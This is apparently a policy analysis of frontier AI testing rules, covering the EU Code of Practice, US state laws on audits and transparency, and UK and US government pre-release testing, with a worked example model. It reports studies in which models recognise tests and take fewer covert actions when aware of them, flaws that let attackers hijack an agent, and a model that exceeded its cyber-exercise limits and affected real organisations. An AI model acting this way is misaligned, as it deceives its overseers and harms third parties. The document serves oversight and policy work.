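A complete and honest report can still be wrong if the tests are misleading. Tests can mislead partly because models can often tell when they are being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one transcript of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. The human baseline was 0.92.

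Tests understate how often a model misbehaves if it behaves better when it recognises a test. Suppose a model would try to deceive its users in 5% of difficult situations, but recognises 80% of tests and never does so in those. Testers would measure a rate of 1% instead of 5%.

Schoen and colleagues (2025) found experimental evidence for this effect in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information, and then tested them in more than 180 environments. Covert actions by the o3 model fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test. When the researchers changed how aware the models were of being tested, greater awareness reduced covert actions and lower awareness increased them. The training probably helped, but o3's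 rate of covert actions may be higher than 0.4% in ordinary use.

Both studies used models that are now more than a year old. Newer models are more capable, so there is little reason to assume they are worse at recognising tests. Under the Code, deception includes detecting an evaluation and underperforming, and developers must use state-of-the-art methods to reduce this risk. The state laws don't require such methods, though a company can promise to use them in its framework.

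Short testing periods are another limit. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups only days to test recent models, compared with several months previously. Testers had six months with GPT-4, and one of them told the newspaper that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automated tests save time on known risks but are less likely to find unforeseen ones. The Code's 20 business days would have been a clear improvement on a few days, but not long enough to find the capabilities that took GPT-4's testers two months to discover.

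A third problem described in the same report is that testers often work on an earlier version of the model than the one the company releases. OpenAI said the versions were almost identical, and they may well have been, but a little more training, a new tool or more computing time per answer can noticeably change what a model can do. In the EU, a signatory that deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines its safety case must finish a new assessment and update its report before releasing the change. The states require a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" version, but each company sets the criteria for "substantial" in its own framework.

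For Model A, the company should rerun its main tests on the exact version it plans to release, both with and without the new filter. It should also run the tests carefully, because a capable model with its refusals removed can do real damage if it escapes the test environment.

Tests before release won't find everything, so the Code also requires monitoring afterwards. A developer might collect users' complaints, pay people who find flaws or search public forums for signs of misuse. If criminals began sharing a reliable way round Model A's filter in April, the 3% result from February would no longer support the release, and the company would have to update its model report.

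### The calendar for 1 March 2027

The dates below are for a company that has signed the Code, sends its internal-use summaries at the end of each quarter, and uses Model A as the reference for Model B. They are not adjusted for public holidays. The Illinois entries are based on the reading that transparency reports and internal-use summaries start in 2027.

| Date | Where | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
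| 1 January 2027 | New York and Illinois | Disclosure statements on file if the company already develops or uses the model there; otherwise by 1 March | Nothing |
| 4–29 January | EU | Full evaluations over 20 business days | Risk identification |
| 1–19 February | EU | Second round of safeguard tests; decision on release | Benchmarks against Model A; decision on release |
| 22 February | EU | Model report sent early to the AI Office | Nothing yet |
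| 1 March, by release | EU | Technical documentation ready; training summary published | Model report sent to the AI Office; technical documentation ready; training summary published |
| 1 March, by release | California, New York and Illinois | Transparency report published | Nothing |
| 1 March, by release | California | Statement on training datasets published | Statement on training datasets published |
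| 22 March | EU | Nothing, because the report went in early | Last day for the full report if the company used the permitted delay |
| 31 March | California, New York and Illinois | Summary of any assessment of internal-use risks | Nothing |
| 22 August | EU | Updated model report, unless an exception applies | No routine update while Model B still counts as similarly safe |

The company chose the 20 days of testing and the February dates, but the laws and the Code impose the duties on 1 March. The plan leaves only a week between Model A's report and the launch. If the second round of safeguard tests fails, the company will almost certainly have to delay Model A's release. It could still release Model B on time by comparing it with an older model that meets the conditions for a safe reference.

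## Using independent evaluators and auditors

So far, the company behind Model A has tested its own model and judged its own results. Outside evaluators and auditors can check that work. Evaluators test the model, for example by trying to make it break into a network. Auditors examine the company, checking whether its records show that it followed its safety framework and the law.

According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), most existing rules have developers assess and disclose their own risks, but Illinois has added independent verification. Illinois relies on auditors, while the EU's Code of Practice relies on evaluators.

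| | Outside tests of the model | Outside audit of the company |
|---|---|---|
| EU, under the Code | Required before release, with two exceptions | Only "as appropriate" |
| Illinois | Developer describes any it used | Required every year from 2028 |
| California and New York | Developer describes any it used | Not required |
| US federal government and UK | Voluntary | Not required |

### Evaluators under the Code

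The AI Act requires adversarial testing but doesn't require outsiders to do it. That rule comes from the Code's safety chapter, so it applies only to signatories. For each systemic risk, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test the model as well as its own staff, with two exceptions:

1. The model is similarly safe or safer than a reference model on that risk.
2. The developer searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still couldn't appoint anyone qualified.

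A developer that uses the second exception must treat the missing tests as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it would normally act when Model A takes over the simulated network in two of ten runs, it might act after one instead. The company could have opened its call for evaluators on 2 November and closed it on 27 November, leaving December for contracts and background checks so that the evaluators were ready for 4 January 2027.

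The Code's glossary, reproduced in *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines evaluators as independent only if they do not depend on the developer financially, operationally or in management, and the developer does not control their conclusions. A single fee probably doesn't create dependence, but a firm that earned most of its income from one developer would struggle to meet this definition. Evaluators also need expertise in the risk, experience testing models and good information security.

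Outside evaluators must get the same kind of access, time and resources as the in-house team. The company may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without their permission, because it could use them to train the next version to pass the tests.

The Code does not specify how much access is adequate in a particular case, and outside evaluators have typically had limited access, information and time, which affects what they can find. Schoen and colleagues, who included staff of the outside evaluator Apollo Research, could read the reasoning of OpenAI's models and noticed that the models often suspected they were being tested. Evaluators who saw only the models' answers could easily have missed this.

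Outside evaluators can't veto a release. But the developer must include any available reports from them in its model report, as far as confidentiality allows, and explain whether and how their findings influenced its release decision. If it used no outside evaluators, it must show which exception applied.

Outside testing continues after release. Unless the model is similarly safe or safer on the risk in question, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the Code's conditions, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. If a university team told the developer on 1 April about a way round Model A's filter, the team could usually publish by mid-May.

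### The Illinois audit

From 1 January 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10 of the state's Act. That section covers the safety framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and the ban on misleading statements. The required audit doesn't cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which are in other sections.

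The Illinois General Assembly's text requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and to have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, though the developer may pay the auditor if the payment doesn't depend on the result. This standard is less strict than the Code's definition of independence, and the text doesn't specify whether a large consulting contract counts as a financial interest.

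The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of everything the developer published under the Act. Its report must contain:

- a finding on whether the developer has "substantially complied" with Section 10;
- any material deviations, the reasons for them, and recommendations for better compliance;
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the developer has put senior staff in charge and given them enough power;
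- the audit's methods, the people involved and any conflicts of interest;
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The signature certifies what the auditor found about compliance. It doesn't certify that the model is safe.

Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy on its website and send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and the state emergency management agency. DLA Piper points out that the Act gives no state body an explicit right to an unredacted copy. However, the Act exempts unredacted audit reports held by officials from public records requests, so legislators may have expected officials to obtain some.

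The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so the first reports may not appear until late 2028 or later. Levi and colleagues suggest that developers consider a trial audit before the duty begins. Autumn 2027 would be a sensible time for Model A's developer, because the company could still fix its record-keeping before an auditor's criticism became public.

### What California and New York leave to the developer

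Morrison Foerster notes that neither California nor New York requires an audit. A large developer only has to state in its framework and transparency reports how outside parties were involved, if at all, and a developer whose framework promises no outside testing could truthfully report that none were.

A July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required a yearly third-party audit of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to *SB 53*, an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators dropped the audit requirement before the bill passed.

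Where companies have no duty to use independent auditors, their commitments to do so vary. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) found one safety framework that required regular independent audits of security controls and another that mentioned auditing only as an example of a safeguard. Two more didn't mention internal or external audits.

### Proposals in Massachusetts, California and Virginia

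The Massachusetts proposal would require both kinds of check. It is part of the state Senate's version of an economic development bill and would add chapter 93M to the state's General Laws. The proposal will lapse unless the House and Senate agree on a text by 5 January 2027, when the current legislature ends.

The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), the text of an amendment offered on 23 July, would require a yearly audit much like the one in Illinois. It would also require an independent evaluator to assess a large developer's frontier models for each category of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. The evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models, form its own view of the risks and examine whether the models could automate AI research. It would also review the developer's latest public risk report, state any disagreement with it and publish its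 own findings.

If the bill passed, both duties would start on 1 January 2027 for most existing large developers, leaving them almost no time to prepare. Anthropic and safety groups support the AI provisions, while OpenAI and Google oppose them, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*.

California's AB 1 would go further by having the state assign the evaluators. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the bill on 7 December 2026, and it still has to pass both chambers and get the governor's signature. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that developers would have to assess and address severe threats before internal use as well as before release. One such threat is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

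In *RTFB*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes the bill as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and real enforcement. He strongly endorses it but expects technical fixes. The bill would also lower the compute threshold to 10^25 FLOP, so it would cover Model B. Model B could now go on sale without any outside check, because it is below the states' threshold and may qualify for the Code's exemption for similarly safe models.

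California's SB 813 prepares for outside assessments without requiring developers to undergo them. It became law on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and MLex (2026) describes it as a framework for independent assessments of AI safety risks. CIO Dive describes the system California is trying to build as the first step toward any later audit requirement.

Virginia has only ordered a study of independent verification organisations, expert bodies that would check whether AI systems meet safety standards. Governor Abigail Spanberger signed the bill, SB 384, in April 2026, according to Fathom (2026), a group that supports the idea. Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* directs a legislative commission to examine what such a system would cost and how other states assess AI. If the commission favours the idea, it must also consider whether the state could license these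 bodies. Its report was due by 1 November 2026. The law places no duty on developers, whereas the draft Great American AI Act in Congress would require large developers to hire federally licensed verification bodies.

### Can outsiders do the job?

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own body, says in its *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the House, replied that a "robust ecosystem" of auditors was already developing, according to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*.

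The shortage matters less for audits than for evaluations. Illinois requires only one audit a year from each large developer, and it gave auditors until 2028 to prepare. There are probably a dozen or so such developers at most. Under the Massachusetts proposal, ten developers would need about thirty evaluations a year, each covering several kinds of risk. The proposal tries to increase the supply of evaluators by requiring the Attorney General to provide resources and funding for new evaluation groups.

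TechNet, an industry coalition, raised a different problem with the Illinois bill. It said auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). AI safety has no equivalent of the detailed accounting rules that financial auditors use to check a company's accounts.

Illinois asks auditors to compare a company's conduct with the Act and with the company's own framework, not to decide what counts as safe. If a company promises 200 hours of attacks on its safeguards, the auditor can check whether it did them. TechNet's objection does apply to vague promises such as "appropriate safeguards". The lack of standards is a bigger problem for evaluators, since two competent teams can test the same model in different ways and disagree about how dangerous it is.

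### Who pays the auditor

An auditor that wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from the energy company Enron for auditing and about $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that hid much of Enron's debt, and Enron collapsed the next year. In 2002, Congress banned auditors from selling most consulting services to the public companies they audit and created a board to inspect audit firms, though companies still pay their auditors. Illinois has no similar body to inspect AI audits.

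Experimental evidence also comes from environmental audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. In a two-year experiment, economists including Esther Duflo instead assigned auditors to some factories at random and paid them from a central fund, while others rechecked some of the readings. These auditors passed far fewer factories that were over the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The same conflict of interest arises when AI developers choose and pay their own evaluators, although catastrophic risk is much harder to measure than smoke.

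AB 1 is closest to the Gujarat design because the state would choose the evaluators. Massachusetts would let developers choose and pay them, but evaluators and auditors would have to certify their independence to the Attorney General and disclose their funding and other work for the developer. The Attorney General could also arrange pooled funding and publish ratings of evaluators. Illinois has the weakest protection of the three because it only bans financial interests and payments that depend on the result.

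### Keeping the weights safe

Every outsider with access to a model might leak it or lose a password. The danger is greatest with a version that has no safeguards. But evaluators rarely need a copy of the weights. They can test the model through an online connection that the developer controls, or on the developer's own computers. Auditors mostly need documents, such as test logs and the minutes of release decisions.

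Developers can also use security as an excuse to obstruct an audit. Illinois lets them insist on review at their own offices and restrict note-taking and copying. An auditor who can't take notes will find it hard to compare hundreds of test records with a long framework. The Massachusetts text allows only "reasonable" security protocols, a word the Illinois Act leaves out. An Illinois auditor who faces such restrictions should describe them in its report, which has to cover its methods and the information it reviewed.

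### Audits that only check paperwork

Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the Illinois law, raised this objection himself. Dougherty reported his example of a company that does everything in its framework and has an outsider confirm it, yet releases a model that is "still a risky thing to have out in the world". Wisor called the law a huge step forward but wanted outsiders to judge the risks too.

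Even an auditor who only reviews paperwork can answer questions that outsiders currently can't. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor under the Illinois Act could have asked for OpenAI's evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy. The auditor would then have had to say whether releasing the model without the extra safeguards was a material deviation, and the public would have seen at least a redacted answer.

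### A weak framework, followed to the letter

Suppose Model A's developer releases an upgraded version in February 2028, when all the Illinois duties apply. Its framework says:

> Before release, we ask the model 200 written questions about cyberattacks. If it answers at least 180 correctly, we add safeguards. If not, we release it.

The upgraded model answers 170 questions correctly. The company records the score, its risk officer signs the form, and the model goes on sale without extra safeguards.

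The Illinois auditor finds that the test log and the form match the framework. It reports that the company has substantially complied, with no material deviations on this point. It might recommend better record-keeping, but it would not have to recommend a harder test, because the Act only calls for recommendations on compliance. The auditor would have more to report if the company had also announced that the model posed no serious cyber risk, because Section 10 bans misleading statements. The company would probably reply that it had relied on its test in good faith.

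An evaluator working under the Code gets the model before release, removes its refusals and gives it hacking tools. The model takes over the simulated network in four runs out of ten. The evaluator concludes that the model can carry out serious attacks unaided and that the written questions failed to reveal this. The company would have to justify the release to the AI Office, which would have the evaluator's findings and could object that 200 written questions are not a state-of-the-art evaluation.

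The auditor could also find a problem when the evaluator found none. If the company had committed in its framework to 200 hours of attacks on the safeguards but stopped after 120, the auditor would have reported the missing 80 hours, even if the safeguards had held up when the evaluator tested them.

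## Giving government testers access before release

Governments can also test models themselves. Their testers may have classified knowledge of weapons or cyberattacks that private evaluators lack, and they can warn hospitals, banks or power companies about what they find. AISI in Britain and CAISI in the United States test models before release with developers' permission. The EU's AI Office has a legal right to test models, but it will usually have grounds to do so only after release.

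| | UK: AISI | US: CAISI | US: June 2026 scheme | EU: Article 92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks | AISI | CAISI, sometimes with other agencies | A group of agencies including the National Security Agency | AI Office, or experts it appoints |
| For what | Early access, often with safeguards off | Early access, often with safeguards off | Early access to models with advanced cyber capabilities | Access to any general-purpose model, including source code |
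| How long before release | Whatever the developer agrees | Whatever the developer agrees | Up to 30 days before other early users get the model | No set period |
| Can the developer refuse? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not without risking a fine |
| After a bad result | Developer decides what to do | Developer decides what to do | Developer decides, but officials help choose the early users | Commission can require changes, or restrict or recall the model |

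### How AISI tests models

AISI has to agree access with each company. It tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks or help with chemical and biological weapons, how persuasive they are, and how easily people can get round their safeguards. Its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, drew on two years of tests of more than 30 models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that AISI's testing software, Inspect, is free for anyone to use and that several other national institutes have adopted it.

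According to the same article, AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities through tests before release. Developers have described some of the fixes. In September 2025 OpenAI said that AISI had reported more than a dozen weaknesses in OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. The company said it had responded with engineering fixes, changes to how it enforced its policies, and further training of the filters that screen requests.

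The public mostly sees scores from these tests. The AI Security Institute's April 2026 report on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview described a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, which the institute estimated would need 20 hours of human work. The model was the first to finish, taking over the whole network in three of its ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) can test a model without anyone's permission once its weights are public, but by then a bad result comes too late to change the release. AISI found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, had cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier.

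### The December 2026 report

On 1 December 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) published results for three OpenAI models on a harder simulated network called Zero Energy. Its *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that the network's designers had reviewed its security and had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 runs without human help. According to the accompanying blog post, GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

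Twelve successes out of twelve is strong evidence even though the sample is small, because a model with a true success rate of 75% would manage it only about 3% of the time. But Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three advantages the models had: AISI had switched off the cyber safeguards, the simulation had no security team watching for intruders, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start. So the test doesn't show how likely a customer with the public version would be to break into a company's network.

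The report did give the public an outside check on a developer's risk rating. OpenAI had rated both Astra models "Critical" for cyber risk, and AISI said its results supported that rating. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex ten months earlier, outsiders had only OpenAI's own account.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre then warned organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). By then OpenAI had released both models. AISI could not have stopped the releases, but a developer that gets such results privately before a launch still has time to add safeguards.

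### When access stopped in September 2026

In early September 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1 without first giving AISI access to it. This was reportedly the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Anthropic said that only some US organisations could use the model and that it was working with the US government to extend access to others.

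Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg. A senior US official said the administration wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners got the models, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) lists the affected models as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched two days before the Politico story.

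The administration then changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give AISI early access without falling out with the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. This figure excludes the earlier weeks when AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1.

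A third party asked both companies to stop, and no British law gave them a reason to refuse. Nothing in these reports suggests that either company had fallen out with AISI. In November, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee concluded in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation "does not guarantee access to new models before release". The report lists the lack of a statutory power among ten gaps in British policy.

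### CAISI's agreements

CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased leading models, according to NIST. The number of models tested before release may be lower, because the agreements also cover tests after release and CAISI can evaluate one model several times.

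The agreements let CAISI test in classified environments, and specialists from other agencies can take part. A nuclear weapons scientist could therefore judge whether a model's answer was dangerous without telling the developer exactly why. The agreements are meant to produce "voluntary product improvements", so CAISI, like AISI, can tell a developer about a problem but can't make the developer fix it.

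Developers do fix flaws that government testers find. In 2025 CAISI found two in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on the customer's behalf. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the agent about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. CAISI had studied the product before release but found these flaws afterwards, which is a good reason for testing agreements to continue after launch.

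The centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), faces questions about its independence. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS News. A developer might reasonably worry that test results could reach people with political aims, and the public might worry that officials would play down a bad result for a favoured company.

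### The order of 2 June 2026

President Trump's June order created a second route, for models that are unusually good at cyberattacks. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) sets out how it is meant to work:

1. Within 60 days, which meant by 1 August, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA were to design a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA has the final say on which models count as "covered frontier models".
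2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building will qualify.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

The 30 days are therefore counted back from the day the first outside partners get the model, which may be weeks before the public launch. An earlier draft reportedly allowed up to 90 days. The White House withdrew that draft on 21 May, after Trump reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back in competition with Chinese ones.

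The scheme could cover a small model because the NSA uses a test of ability, not a compute threshold. Model B is below the states' threshold, but the NSA could still classify it as covered if it proved to be excellent at hacking. Because the benchmark is classified, developers can't check it themselves, so a company that wants to know whether Model B is covered has to ask the government.

According to Arnold & Porter, it was unclear when the order came out which protections would keep developers' material out of public records requests and lawsuits, partly because a law on sharing cybersecurity information was due to expire on 30 September 2026. A developer should therefore get confidentiality terms in writing before it hands anything over.

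The order creates no licence, but it does not specify what happens to a company that does not take part. Arnold & Porter thinks this lets agencies create incentives, for example through government contracts.

### From voluntary scheme to White House requests

Within weeks of the order, the administration was reportedly taking a larger role than the order describes. In July, two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the White House was dictating which companies could use the newest models, which Anthropic and OpenAI had previously decided themselves. The administration had also asked OpenAI to restrict its release of GPT-5.6. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases, according to CNBC's story, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Both accounts could be accurate, since a company may treat a White House request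 as an order even if it has no legal force.

The known government interventions delayed access for some customers by limiting who could use a model. GPT-5.6 went to a restricted group first, and Mythos 5.1 went only to US organisations, so a bank in Frankfurt that wanted either model had to wait. Neither case shows that officials held back a model because it had failed a test, and American testers don't publish results in a way that would let anyone check.

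On 29 September, the White House announced another executive order and an accord with industry (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The six signatories are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. They agreed to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and to meet January deadlines for control standards and board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

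Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but are not among the five companies named as having CAISI agreements. Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but did not sign the accord. A company can therefore promise the White House an audit without agreeing to let CAISI test its models.

### The EU's right to test

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model, but only after consulting the AI Board. The Office can do this when the information it has obtained from the developer isn't enough to judge whether the developer is complying. It can also do it to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.

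The office can run the evaluation itself or appoint independent experts, including members of the scientific panel. It can demand access through an API (a connection that lets other software use the model) or by other technical means, including source code. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the office may first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer to ask about the company's own tests and safeguards. A formal request for access must state its purpose, its reasons and a deadline.

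Suppose the biology samples in Model A's report are mostly refusals, and the company sends only a short summary when asked for more evidence. The AI Office could then open a dialogue, and if that failed, demand access to the version without refusals and appoint two biologists to test it. If they found that the model gave expert help with a dangerous pathogen, the Commission could require better safeguards or, in the worst case, take the model off the market.

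All of this would probably happen after 1 March. The model report can arrive as late as release day, and the AI Office normally needs to read it before concluding that the evidence is inadequate. The office could try to act sooner if the safety framework it received in October had raised doubts, but the company might object that Article 92 doesn't cover a model not yet on the market. The EU has the strongest right of access of the three, but it has no equivalent of the weeks that AISI and CAISI get with a model before launch.

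Until August 2026 the AI Office could only ask developers for access, much as AISI does. That month it sent requests for information, which usually come before an evaluation. Christoph also doubts that the office has enough people. The unit for systemic-risk models is small, and few outside experts are qualified to help. A report by the group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. AISI already has more than 100 technical staff.

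### Consent or compulsion

Supporters of voluntary testing say it builds trust, because a developer that can leave at any time has less to fear from showing testers a model with its safeguards removed, while one that a regulator can fine will disclose only what its lawyers say it must. CAISI's 40 evaluations and the dozens of vulnerabilities AISI has found show that companies share a good deal. It is harder to know whether trust is the reason, because the companies also want government customers and good relations with the White House, and some may expect a stricter law if they refuse.

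Testing with the developer's consent is faster than compelling access. AISI and CAISI can start as soon as a model is ready, without showing that anything is wrong. The AI Office has to collect information, find it inadequate and consult the Board before it can begin. That process suits an investigation, but it is too slow for a test that has to finish before launch.

Intelligence agencies can contribute secret knowledge, which is a good reason for governments to test models in addition to private evaluators. People often count this expertise as another advantage of the voluntary approach, but it has little bearing on whether developers should be able to refuse testing, because the NSA would know just as much about cyberattacks if testing were compulsory.

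The main argument for a legal right to access is that testers don't have to bargain for it. A body that depends on consent may accept an early version of the model, or five days of testing instead of twenty, because it wants to be invited back. It may also hesitate to publish something embarrassing. AISI showed some independence in August 2026, when it published a report on how Anthropic's Mythos 5 had misbehaved in one of AISI's own tests. But outsiders can't see which tests AISI asked for and didn't get.

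The events of September 2026 are the best evidence that relying on companies' consent can fail, but a British law would not necessarily have prevented them. The models, the companies and most of their computers are in the United States. A legal duty to share a model with AISI would have given Anthropic a good reason to refuse an informal White House request. It would have been much less help against a binding American order. Bloomberg reported that earlier that year the US government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. The AI Office could face the same obstacle if it demanded access under Article 92.

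Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI depend less on early access. They suggest that it help build up a British industry of private evaluators and do more research on technical problems such as tracing what AI agents do. That would keep the institute useful if access were interrupted again, but it would not replace the tests AISI could not run.

Testers could combine the two approaches by asking for access first and using a legal power only if a developer refused or offered too little. The EU could do this now if the AI Office arranged voluntary tests before release and kept Article 92 in reserve, though the office would need many more testers. Britain and the US would each need a statute.

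### The order of approaches for Model A

The company behind Model A should approach the US government first and the UK government at almost the same time. Since October the White House has reportedly accepted early access for AISI, so the two governments should be able to test in parallel. But the policy changed twice in a few weeks, and the company needs a plan in case it changes again.

| Date | Who | Step |
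|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | CAISI, NSA and AISI | Agree on dates, versions, security, confidentiality and publication; ask the NSA whether Model A or Model B is likely to be covered |
| 4 January 2027 | US testers | Start of 30 days with Model A, refusals removed |
| 4 January | AISI | Start of tests on the same version, unless Washington objects |
| 1–19 February | AISI and CAISI | Attacks on the new answer filter, using the version planned for release |
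| 3 February | Trusted partners | Earliest access if the US testers use all 30 days |
| 22 February | AI Office | Model report, including the testers' findings as far as confidentiality allows |
| 1 March | Public | Release |

If the US government again insisted on going first, AISI could not start until 3 February, leaving it 13 working days before the company's release decision on 19 February. Twenty working days, the Code's example of an adequate period, would end on 2 March, the day after the launch. The company would have to either accept a shorter British test or delay the release.

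The December agreements should also address the risk that the tests themselves cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of AISI's 43 runs with Mythos 5, the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was then its standard practice in cyber tests but no longer is. Model A's developer should ask each tester to use a sealed network, agree with them on who watches the runs, and keep the weights on the developer's own computers.

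The company should also settle in advance who may see the results. It needs AISI's permission to include AISI's findings in the model report it sends to the EU's AI Office. Classified findings from the NSA may never reach the AI Office, and the company might not even be allowed to mention them.

The company doesn't have to give either government access, but it can't ignore what their testers find. Suppose AISI reports on 17 February that it has found a way past Model A's filter that gets answers to 40 of the 500 prohibited requests, or 8%. The limit in the company's framework is 5%, but the clause counts only methods found by the company's own independent team, whose best result was 3%. Read literally, the framework allows the release. Under the Code, however, the company would have to consider AISI's result when deciding whether the risk was acceptable, and it would struggle to justify deciding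 that it was. If it then said in its public transparency report that its safeguards had held, it could break the state laws on misleading statements. It would have eight working days to fix the filter and retest it before 1 March, or it would have to postpone the launch.

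## Whether Britain should make testing compulsory

Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful AI developers. It has governed for more than two years without introducing a bill, so AISI still has to ask developers for access to every model it tests before release. MPs want a law, but ministers argue that one could leave Britain without the best models.

### The bill that Labour promised

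In May 2024 the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged the next government to be ready to legislate quickly if regulators turned out to lack the powers they needed. According to Computer Weekly, the committee's members were already worried that some developers had reportedly not let AISI test their models, despite agreeing to do so at Bletchley six months earlier.

Labour's manifesto then promised "binding regulation" for the handful of companies that make the most powerful models. According to ControlAI, a campaign group, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said Labour would work to make the companies' voluntary commitments mandatory. The new government told MPs that it would soon consult on a law for these companies and put AISI on a statutory footing, according to Radmore's summary in *Government responds on governance of AI*. Ministers created AISI by their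 own decision, and they could close it or change its job without asking Parliament. An Act would make that harder and could also give the institute powers.

Ministers hoped to publish the bill before Christmas 2024. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that they had delayed it until the summer, partly to stay close to the Trump administration. In June it reported a further delay of at least a year, because ministers wanted a bigger bill that would also cover copyright. On 18 September 2026 the Guardian reported that Keir Starmer's government had also worked on compulsory tests before launch, but that this work had lapsed. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had been drafting the law and housed AISI, no longer exists. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now works across the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

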